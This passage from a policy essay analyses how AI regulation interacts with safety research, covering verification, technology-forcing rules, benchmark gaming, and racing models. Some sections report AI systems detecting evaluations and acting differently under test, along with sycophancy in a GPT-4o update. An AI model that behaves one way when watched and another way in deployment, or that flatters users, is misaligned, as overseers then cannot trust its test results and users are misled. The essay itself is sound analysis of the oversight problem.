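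In the model above, a rule either passes or fails, but in the sulphur case a lower expected cost led politicians to choose a stricter rule. The research that lowered that cost was about how to design a regulation, which is governance work. Similar work might make AI rules cheaper without any progress in safety methods.

The sulphur case also supports the worry that rules settle at whatever is affordable. The health benefits, which weren't the law's main purpose, appear to have reached about $50 billion a year by 2010, many times the cost. A much stricter cap would therefore probably have been worthwhile. But in setting the cap, the White House had looked at where the costs began to climb, not at how much harm the remaining pollution would do.

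Who paid also mattered. Congress gave most of the permits to the power companies for free, because having to buy permits as well as cut emissions would have roughly doubled the law's cost to them. Chan and colleagues consider the free permits critical to winning over, or at least quieting, the midwestern companies that burned high-sulphur coal.

### Cheaper verification and agreements

The sulphur law required power plants to install continuous emissions monitors. The monitors were expensive, and one participant at a workshop that Chan and colleagues drew on had originally opposed them but later came to see them as central to the programme's legitimacy. Penalties for excess emissions were automatic and much higher than the expected cost of complying, and compliance was nearly perfect.

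Regulators have no comparable way to verify compliance with AI rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also required reports on large models. But *Position* noted in 2024 that there was no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. One proposal is to build chips that report or limit the computations they perform. Without something like this, dishonest developers can avoid compliance costs by not reporting, so weak verification also increases the competitive disadvantage a rule creates for honest developers.

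Verification matters even more between countries, because no court can force a state to comply. In an invented example, an agreement is worth 50 to each country over its lifetime. A country that cheats gains 10 a month until the other side finds out, and then the agreement collapses. If monitors have a 10 percent chance of catching it each month, cheating lasts 10 months on average and gains 100, which is more than the agreement is worth. If the chance is 25 percent, cheating lasts four months on average and gains 40, which is less.

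Research that improves the monitors would therefore make the agreement possible, and a penalty could too. If the cheater also lost 60 through trade restrictions, cheating would leave it worse off even with the weaker monitors, since it would gain 100 and lose 110.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It was easier to monitor because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and the industry already had a reliable system for reporting production. Chips might be similarly easy to count, since few companies make the most advanced ones, but counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Checking whether a model is safe is even harder when the model can often tell that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra can.

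### What AI laws have required

The clearest comparison for AI is between two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

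| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Published safety framework, report on each new model, reports of serious incidents | Safety framework, risk assessment, security, reports of serious incidents |
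| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | None | Independent evaluation in most cases |

SB 53 and SB 1047 are easier to compare by the duties they impose than by the dollar cost of compliance. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write and publish documents and file reports. SB 1047 would have added audits and a duty of reasonable care that the state could enforce in court, and developers could not have been sure how much safety work would satisfy that duty. Companies may prefer a duty with a high but known cost to an open-ended one.

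SB 53 mostly codified what the leading companies already did. They had frontier safety policies, and when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many others already followed. This fits part of Critch's argument, because the companies had shown that they could meet the law's demands. The law can still change the behaviour of companies that lag behind.

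SB 1047 and SB 53 aren't good evidence that cheaper safety methods get laws passed. Complying with SB 53 was cheaper mainly because it required less. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Codifying existing practice also doesn't necessarily stop developers from weakening it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and explain why. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. It could require Anthropic to publish and justify the change but couldn't prevent it.

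The EU's AI Act is a partial exception to the idea that safety methods have to exist before regulation can pass. It requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with state-of-the-art methods. According to *Position*, tests for many of the risks didn't exist when EU governments approved the act in 2024. Legislators passed the requirement anyway and left the details for later. It becomes stricter without a new vote as researchers develop better tests, although developers and regulators can still disagree about what counts as the state of the art.

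## How regulation increases, reduces or misdirects safety work

A safety rule changes what companies work on. The EU has required tests that didn't exist yet, which may lead someone to develop them. But a rule can also give a company a reason to do less safety work than before, or to move staff from useful work to work that a regulator can see.

### Demanding technology that doesn't exist

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that no existing technology can meet, so industry has to develop one that can. The best-known American example is probably the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emissions limits without specifying how to meet them, according to Equitable Growth (2016), an economics think tank.

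The act gave carmakers until 1975 to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90 percent, and until 1976 to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides. Congress knew the technology wasn't ready, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts. An early catalytic converter, which makes exhaust gas less harmful, already existed, but it couldn't work with leaded petrol and nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

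The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for a year if carmakers couldn't meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings the EPA held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. Carmakers won several delays, and the full cuts applied from 1980 and 1981, with a looser limit on nitrogen oxides.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, measured regulation's effect on research by counting companies' US patents on emission controls. They found 2,098 patents applied for between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, when stricter rules were again approaching.

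Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car. Higher costs went with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress passed its most ambitious standards. In 1978–81, after Congress had granted a delay, the relationship was weakly negative. Companies may invest less when they expect a deadline to slip, but Lee and colleagues consider it possible that the companies had already done most of the research by then.

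Because the law left the method open, companies tried several. Honda and Chrysler modified their engines, while Ford and General Motors designed different kinds of converter. Much of the invention came from suppliers that the law didn't regulate. The peer-reviewed version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), repeats this finding. A demanding AI rule might similarly lead both the developers it binds and independent testing companies to do research.

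The 90 percent cut cost about $746 per car, and new cars now remove more than 95 percent of the three pollutants. This is good evidence that a rule can prompt research, though patents are a rough measure of progress. Lee and colleagues didn't know whether the carmakers had funded the work by cutting other research.

The lesson is harder to apply to AI than to exhaust, which regulators can measure in grams per mile. A legislator could require 90 percent fewer successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. But the reduction would have to be measured on a particular set of attacks, and attackers would move on to others.

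### How a weak rule can lower safety

For many AI products, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The game has five steps:

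1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can add safety but not remove it.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, that two companies split it equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5, because adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

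Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level. The developer can then do no safety work, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a tiny profit, so it complies, and safety falls to 0.49.

The table gives the companies' best choices under other floors, calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas with an equal split.

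| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.30 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, most at the bottom of that range, where it falls by about a quarter. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

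The floors in the last row double safety and leave both companies better off. The companies couldn't have achieved this through a voluntary agreement, because if the developer added 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer worse off than with no agreement. Regulation makes the commitment binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask to be regulated.

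Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires under any revenue split except one where a single company takes everything. They find the same effect in simulations where companies choose performance as well as safety. The proof covers only the one-number version of the model with costs like those above, and the model assumes that regulators can measure safety exactly.

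The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, because the harm falls on other people, the developer would add no safety without a rule, so a minimum standard can't make it do less. The model therefore fits reliability, which customers notice, better than catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers of the largest models, and the EU's AI Act covers both those developers and companies that sell high-risk applications. Neither law matches the case in which regulation backfires. A medical regulator's rule that covered only the finished product would come closer.

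### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Some American schools have paid teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, writing and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general problem, in which one person has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them.

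If tasks compete for the same time and attention, rewarding one discourages work on the others, because time spent on them doesn't earn the reward.

Suppose that a safety team divides its effort between tests that a regulator checks and open-ended research that the regulator can't assess. The team cares about both equally. With x units of testing, y units of research and a reward of b for each unit of testing, it maximises

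(12 + b)x + 12y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The first two terms are what the team gains from its work, and the squared terms are the rising cost of effort. The last term makes the tasks compete, because more testing raises the cost of each unit of research. The reward could also be a fine that the team avoids. These numbers are invented:

| Reward per unit of testing | Testing | Research | Safety if the two multiply |
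|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Every increase of 3 in the reward adds four units of testing and removes two units of research. Total effort always rises, so an observer who counted hours would think the rule was working. If safety is the product of testing and research, a small reward raises it and a large one lowers it. If safety depends on whichever is weaker, even the smallest reward lowers it, from 8 to 6. If safety is their sum, every reward raises it.

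Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who doesn't mind how they divide a given amount of effort between two tasks, only one of which is measured. Any reward for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it, so an employer who needs both tasks done should pay a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder offered one would rush, and the homeowner can't easily measure good workmanship.

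Some evidence suggests that businesses behave as the model predicts. Electronics companies tended to sell through their own employees, rather than independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom take this as support for weaker incentives when part of the job is hard to measure.

A regulator can't pay an AI company a fixed wage, but it can choose how much money the company stands to gain or lose on a single test score. The model suggests that when a fine is tied to a narrow test, a large fine is riskier than a modest one.

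### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

The measured task may also have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mostly reflect general ability. If they do, a company can raise its safety score just by training a larger model. They called it safetywashing when companies or researchers present such gains as progress on safety.

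They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

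| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
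| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A law that required better scores on TruthfulQA would mostly reward companies for what they were already doing. A law about jailbreaks, sycophancy or weapons knowledge would require improvements that scaling up doesn't provide, and scaling up makes models worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

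Small technical choices in a standard can also misdirect safety work. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A regulator who used the Brier score to require good calibration would therefore mostly be rewarding accuracy.

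A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful, since a more truthful model is better than a less truthful one, but a rising score on it isn't evidence of extra safety work. Ren and colleagues say that companies safetywash most when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, which would make safetywashing a side effect of governance. They didn't measure this. As an example of misuse, they note that Google DeepMind reported scores on a set of bias questions that the test's designers had included only for comparison.

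The models in the study are now far behind the frontier, so the exact correlations are out of date, but some of the patterns have lasted. Developers now treat GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that its designers intended for research on supervising AI, as a standard test of capability. Sycophancy did not go away as models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said it had begun training on users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. This happened without a regulator, but through the same mechanism as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

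### Passing the test and nothing else

The vehicle rules that forced the development of the catalytic converter later led to a well-known case of cheating on a test. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

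The official emissions test followed a published routine on rollers in a laboratory. Full emission controls had drawbacks for drivers, so a car that used them only in the laboratory was easier to sell. The engineers who wrote the software to do this worked to pass the regulator's test, and none of their effort made the air cleaner.

AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, can also often detect when they are being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers designed to cheat on emissions tests, a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, and the model can recognise those situations, nothing in the training corrects its behaviour elsewhere.

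There is no evidence so far that regulation has caused this in any AI model. But a legally required pass mark would add to the pressure, because a developer would lose money every time a model failed and would have little reason to investigate why a model had passed.

### Research time lost to compliance

A rule could also reduce safety research by taking up researchers' time. Risk reports, audits and incident reports need people who understand the risks, and few people do.

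No AI developer appears to have published how much of its safety staff's time or budget goes to complying with the EU's AI Act or with state laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because it wouldn't show what the same people would otherwise have done. The same information is missing for the car industry, which has been regulated for far longer.

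The burden on the leading companies is probably modest, since SB 53 mostly codified what they already did. But reporting could still take researchers away from their work if they are the only staff who can write a credible risk assessment. The company would then do less research unless it paid for new staff to write the reports.

A rule that reduces safety research can still improve the chance of survival if it strengthens governance enough. In the earlier case, survival needs both research and governance, each at 0.5, and the chance of survival is 25 percent. If compliance lowers research to 0.45, the rule still raises that chance as long as it raises governance above about 0.56.

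There are also reasons to value compliance work for itself:

- It sets a floor. The better companies may gain little, but a basic legal requirement would ask a lot of those that failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment.
- It leaves a record. The EPA's hearings in the 1970s produced information not only for the agency but also for carmakers, their suppliers and consumer advocates, according to Vinsel. A published safety framework similarly lets outsiders notice when a company weakens it.
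- It strengthens safety staff inside the company. A manager who wants to delay a release can more easily win the argument by pointing to a legal duty than by appealing to caution. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report dangers.

The argument about safety staff is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing decisions at similar companies with and without such duties. Some compliance work is also research, for example when a company has to invent a test that the law requires.

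### Making rules harder to game

One remedy is to regulate the outcome and let the company choose the method. The vehicle standards are the best evidence for this, since companies tried several technologies and cars became much cleaner. But Volkswagen was also subject to an outcome-based standard, and it exploited the difference between the emissions the law limited and those the regulator measured in a laboratory. For AI, the nearest thing to an outcome is an incident, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. Penalising incidents leaves less room for gaming, but it only works if the harm is small enough that a regulator survives to impose the penalty.

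Another remedy is to change the tests or hide them. In 2017 the EU began requiring new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads, where traffic and weather vary and software can't rely on a fixed routine. At first it allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, acknowledging the large gap between road and laboratory emissions.

Ren and colleagues' results also support using tests that adapt. Scores on older, fixed sets of difficult questions had correlations of 46 to 82 percent with capability, so more capable models did better on them without any extra safety work. Scores on attacks that search for a model's weaknesses correlated negatively with capability. Using several tests at once also helps, as it did for Anthropic's automated researchers.

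When tests are hidden and changing, companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and regulators find it harder to provide the kind of predictable deadline that encouraged carmakers to invest. A regulator could publish what it will test and keep the questions secret, as school examiners do. This wouldn't help with a model that can detect any test, however new the questions are.

The strongest evidence concerns independent auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone, with two colleagues, ran an experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80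 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

Independent testing also exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, had no stake in the results. Instead of using the official test, they fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit.

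When the EU's code of practice calls for an independent evaluator, the developer generally picks one, which is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the one that replaced it. Access is also a problem, because an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas anyone can buy a car and test it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another, and tie only the first person's pay closely to results. A company could similarly have one team for the testing and reporting required by law and another for open-ended research, with a protected budget that doesn't depend on test scores. This works only if the company can't quietly move people between the teams, so a regulator that wanted to protect research would have to check the research budget as well as the test results.

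## How developers change speed when safety improves

Safety research makes AI development less dangerous, which gives companies a reason to develop faster, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. If companies speed up enough to offset all the safety gains, research won't lower the risk much unless something else limits their speed. That limit matters less if they speed up only a little. Nobody has measured this response in real AI companies, so the evidence comes from economic models, whose results differ.

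### When a racing company stops slowing down

In Gan's model of three racing companies, the value of a month (the hazard that one more month of delay removes) gets smaller as companies slow down. The companies also compete for a prize, commercial leadership of the industry, and a company that arrives late is less likely to win it. Each company stops slowing down when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the value of a month.
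- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the loss from receiving profits a month later, here 0.25 percent.
- κ is how much a head start matters. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ. Gan's value is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 0.5.

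The right-hand side comes to 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

For example, suppose each company is worth 1 without the prize and the prize is worth 3, so each of the three companies has an expected value of 2. If one company delays by a month on its own, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. That costs it 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Getting its profits a month later costs another 0.25 percent. In return, the hazard falls by only a third of V, since the other two companies haven't slowed down. The delay is worthwhile only if a third of V is more than 2.75 percent.

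Under a common rule, all three companies delay together, so no company's chance of winning changes and the hazard falls by the full V. The only loss comes from discounting, so slowing down is worthwhile until V falls to 0.25 percent. A racing company therefore needs a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as it would under a common rule before it will accept the delay.

Gan chose κ to make the right-hand side equal 0.083, the value given earlier for a month at full speed, so the 8.3 percent isn't a measurement.

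Safety research changes V but none of the terms on the right, so better research doesn't make a company more willing to wait. It only changes how much safety the company gains by waiting.

### How much of the gain goes into speed

An earlier table showed how the risk changes with the productivity of safety research when companies keep the same speed. Gan also calculated what happens when they adjust their speed in response.

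| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk if capability research stays at 50% of computing power | Share that racing companies choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If safety research became 1.25 times as productive and no company changed speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less hazard left, an extra month removes less of it, so the companies speed up and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the gain. Across the three higher productivities, it cancels 26 to 34 percent. In the last row, the companies have reached the model's ceiling of 95 percent, since safety research takes the other 5 percent. Without that limit, the speedup would cancel more of the gain.

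In the top row, by contrast, researchers learn slowly, so delay adds little safety and the companies have little reason to slow down. Raising productivity from 0.75 to 1 makes them cut capability research from 95 to 50 percent, and the risk falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if their speed stayed constant. In this model, improvements in safety research encourage restraint at first and speed later. Gan's baseline is close to the turning point, and nobody knows which side of it real companies are on.

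Devoting more computing power to safety has a similar effect to making safety research more productive. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing companies would put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for serving customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent. Gan's equations give a risk of about 46 percent if the companies had kept capability research at 50 percent.

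Some speeding up is sensible when safety research improves. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, making safety research 1.25 times as productive leads to faster development but still lowers the risk from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. That reduction of about 1 percentage point compares with 9 points when the companies race. Better safety research and a rule this strict are substitutes because the rule already removes most of the danger.

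Reducing the reward for being early would also slow the companies. If a head start mattered half as much, for example because customers could easily switch to a later model, the companies would cut capability research to 8 percent and the risk would fall to 49 percent. That is a bigger improvement than making safety research 1.5 times as productive.

### When rivals can answer each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share at the start and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can observe each other's capability and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

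Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year when it races and shrink by 10 percent a year when its rival races. The threshold rises at half of racing speed, and the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the leader is. Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep to the threshold, so racing together isn't worth it if the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

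But a firm that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth. If the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, each firm will therefore pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race. Above 10 percent, slowing down pays even against a rival that never does. In general the two limits are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of racing speed, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own racing and β is the loss from its rival's.

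| Speed of safety progress | Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of racing speed | 6% a year | Racing or pacing |
| 80% of racing speed | 6% a year | Pacing |
| 50% of racing speed | 3% a year | Racing |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. They still use all of the safety progress to go faster, since they advance exactly as fast as the threshold does, but this adds no danger.

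Faster safety progress doesn't always end racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however close the pace of safety progress gets to racing speed. When the two are close, firms that race pull ahead of the threshold only slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less profitable.

Where racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader that waits for a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep the race going. Safety progress may therefore leave both firms racing if each still expects the other to race.

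### Why the two models differ

In Gan's model, companies can't respond to each other's choices. A company that slows down can't hope that its rivals will follow, so it compares what it loses by slowing down with its own small share of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reward rivals that slow down by slowing down too, and can punish racing by racing themselves, which makes pacing possible without a regulator.

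The models also represent safety progress differently. In Gan's, safety research divides the hazard at every level of capability, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the level below which there is no hazard. If research halves the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's game instead, pacing stops being stable and only racing is left, as the last row of the table above shows. The two models mostly agree that companies have less reason to hold back when exceeding the safe level is less dangerous.

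The effect on speed therefore depends on the kind of safety research. A method that lets people supervise more capable systems resembles a faster threshold and could help companies pace themselves. Better containment, which limits the damage from a misbehaving system, resembles a lower hazard, and companies may offset some of the safety gain by going faster. Real methods will often have both effects.

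### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other starts racing. AI companies often use models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose capabilities become visible only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the lead is too large to close.

In the example with a hazard of 6 percent and safety progress at half of racing speed, now with a discount rate of 30 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that developers can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 10 months. These numbers are invented. If safety progress rises to 60 percent of racing speed, the limit rises to nearly three years. If safety research instead lowers the hazard to 5.5 percent, the limit falls to five months.

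Transparency matters only when the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent. Below that range, firms race however quickly they can observe each other, and above it they can sustain pacing at any observation lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in companies, like those Amodei proposed, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. In this range, transparency is a form of governance that complements faster safety progress, because without it a firm may break away even when safety is advancing quickly enough to make pacing attractive.

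### When safer development goes further

In Gan's model, all companies finish at the same level of capability, so better safety changes only how quickly they get there. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with no fixed endpoint. Each develops at full speed until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped.

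In one version of the model, firms that can see each other stop when the hazard equals the rate at which further development raises their profits. Suppose this rate is 20 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 5 percent and doubles with each year of development. The firms stop after two years, and the chance of a disaster along the way is 19 percent.

Suppose safety research halves the hazard at every level of capability. The hazard then starts at 2.5 percent and takes three years to reach 20 percent, so the firms continue for an extra year. The total chance of disaster rises to 22 percent, because the firms face the same dangerous period as before, preceded by a milder year. (These numbers are invented, but the stopping rule is Fudenberg and Koh's.) The firms continue because they care about their profits and not about the harm to everybody else. Competition isn't the cause, since a firm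 with no rival would do the same in this version.

This result is much worse than Gan's, in which companies lost at most about a third of the safety gain by speeding up. Which result is more realistic depends on whether companies are aiming for a fixed goal or will go as far as they can.

Safety research can also lead a company to release a system that nobody would have released otherwise. Suppose a company releases a system if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 percent, although the public would accept only a much lower chance. Research that lowers the chance from 15 to 8 percent leads to a release, and the world's risk from that system rises from zero to 8 percent. Further research would then lower that risk.

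*Racing to Ruin* also finds that if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster occurs. A lower hazard makes this problem worse, because firms must then learn of a rival's stop sooner for stopping to be worthwhile. If firms think it likely enough that a rival will never stop, they race however good the monitoring is.

### Computing prices and the safety tax

Governments could slow development by making computing power more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask when this makes AI safer. They use the model mentioned earlier, in which developers split their spending between safety and performance.

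In this model, θ is the strength of the safety tax. If a system's performance rises by 1 percent, its odds of being safe fall by θ percent unless the developer spends more on safety. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If two identical developers double the computing power they use for both, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent when θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1.

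A tax on computing therefore improves safety only when the safety tax is high. If research lowered θ from 2 to 0.5, keeping the computing tax would make AI less safe. This is a strong form of substitution, because technical progress makes a previously useful policy harmful.

Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many sets of values, so the results haven't been proved to hold in general. The model also omits any benefit from extra months like Gan's, which would favour the tax even when θ is low.

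### Whether reckless companies take the lead

All of these models assume that every company benefits from safety research, or at least that all face the same technology. The forum post discussed earlier, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, starts from the opposite assumption. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It has four premises:

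- More capable companies improve faster than less capable ones.
- Cautious companies develop more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy, cautious companies adopt more of the standards that safety research produces.

The post therefore ranks strong research with weak policy as worse than weak research with weak policy, and strong research with strong policy as better than either. If that is right, research does harm when policy is weak and helps when it is strong, which would make research and governance complements in a very strong sense.

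The premises don't show that research does harm overall, because it also makes the cautious companies safer. Suppose one cautious and one reckless company are equally likely to win, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 20 percent if the cautious company wins and 40 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 30 percent. Research then halves the cautious company's risk to 10 percent but slows the company down. The overall risk rises only if the cautious company's chance of winning drops below a third. With Gan's value for how much a head start matters, the company would have to fall about nine months behind for that to happen. If research lowered its risk only to 15 percent, falling about five months behind would be enough to raise the overall risk.

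Companies have so far accepted much shorter voluntary delays, which Lifland estimates at a few days to a few weeks. The argument would be stronger if precautions were much more burdensome, or if a small lead grew quickly because better models help build their successors.

Gan's model suggests that a reckless lead needn't raise the total risk. When one company almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down a little and the risk falls, even though they get far ahead. But with three companies, the others respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company has without it, and Gan's baseline is exactly at that boundary. All the companies in the model spend the same share on safety, so it can't show how much more dangerous a reckless leader would be.

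In the model by Jensen and colleagues, giving cheaper computing to the developer that fears disaster more can lower safety, because its rival then spends less on safety to keep up. Helping the less fearful developer can work better, since a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. This counts against the forum argument, because a reckless company might become more careful once it was ahead. But this objection doesn't apply to a company that thinks safety is very easy to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs about how hard safety is differ enough, helping the more cautious one is always better.

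The post also concedes that unsafe companies may suffer failures that set them back. This happened to OpenAI in 2026, when it lost two weeks of training and then a product launch to safety failures. The companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the leading developers. Caution doesn't seem to have made them fall behind so far, though they may be rich enough to afford both speed and safety.

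### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, tries to improve safety without touching speed. According to Gan, each company agreed to four layers of protection:
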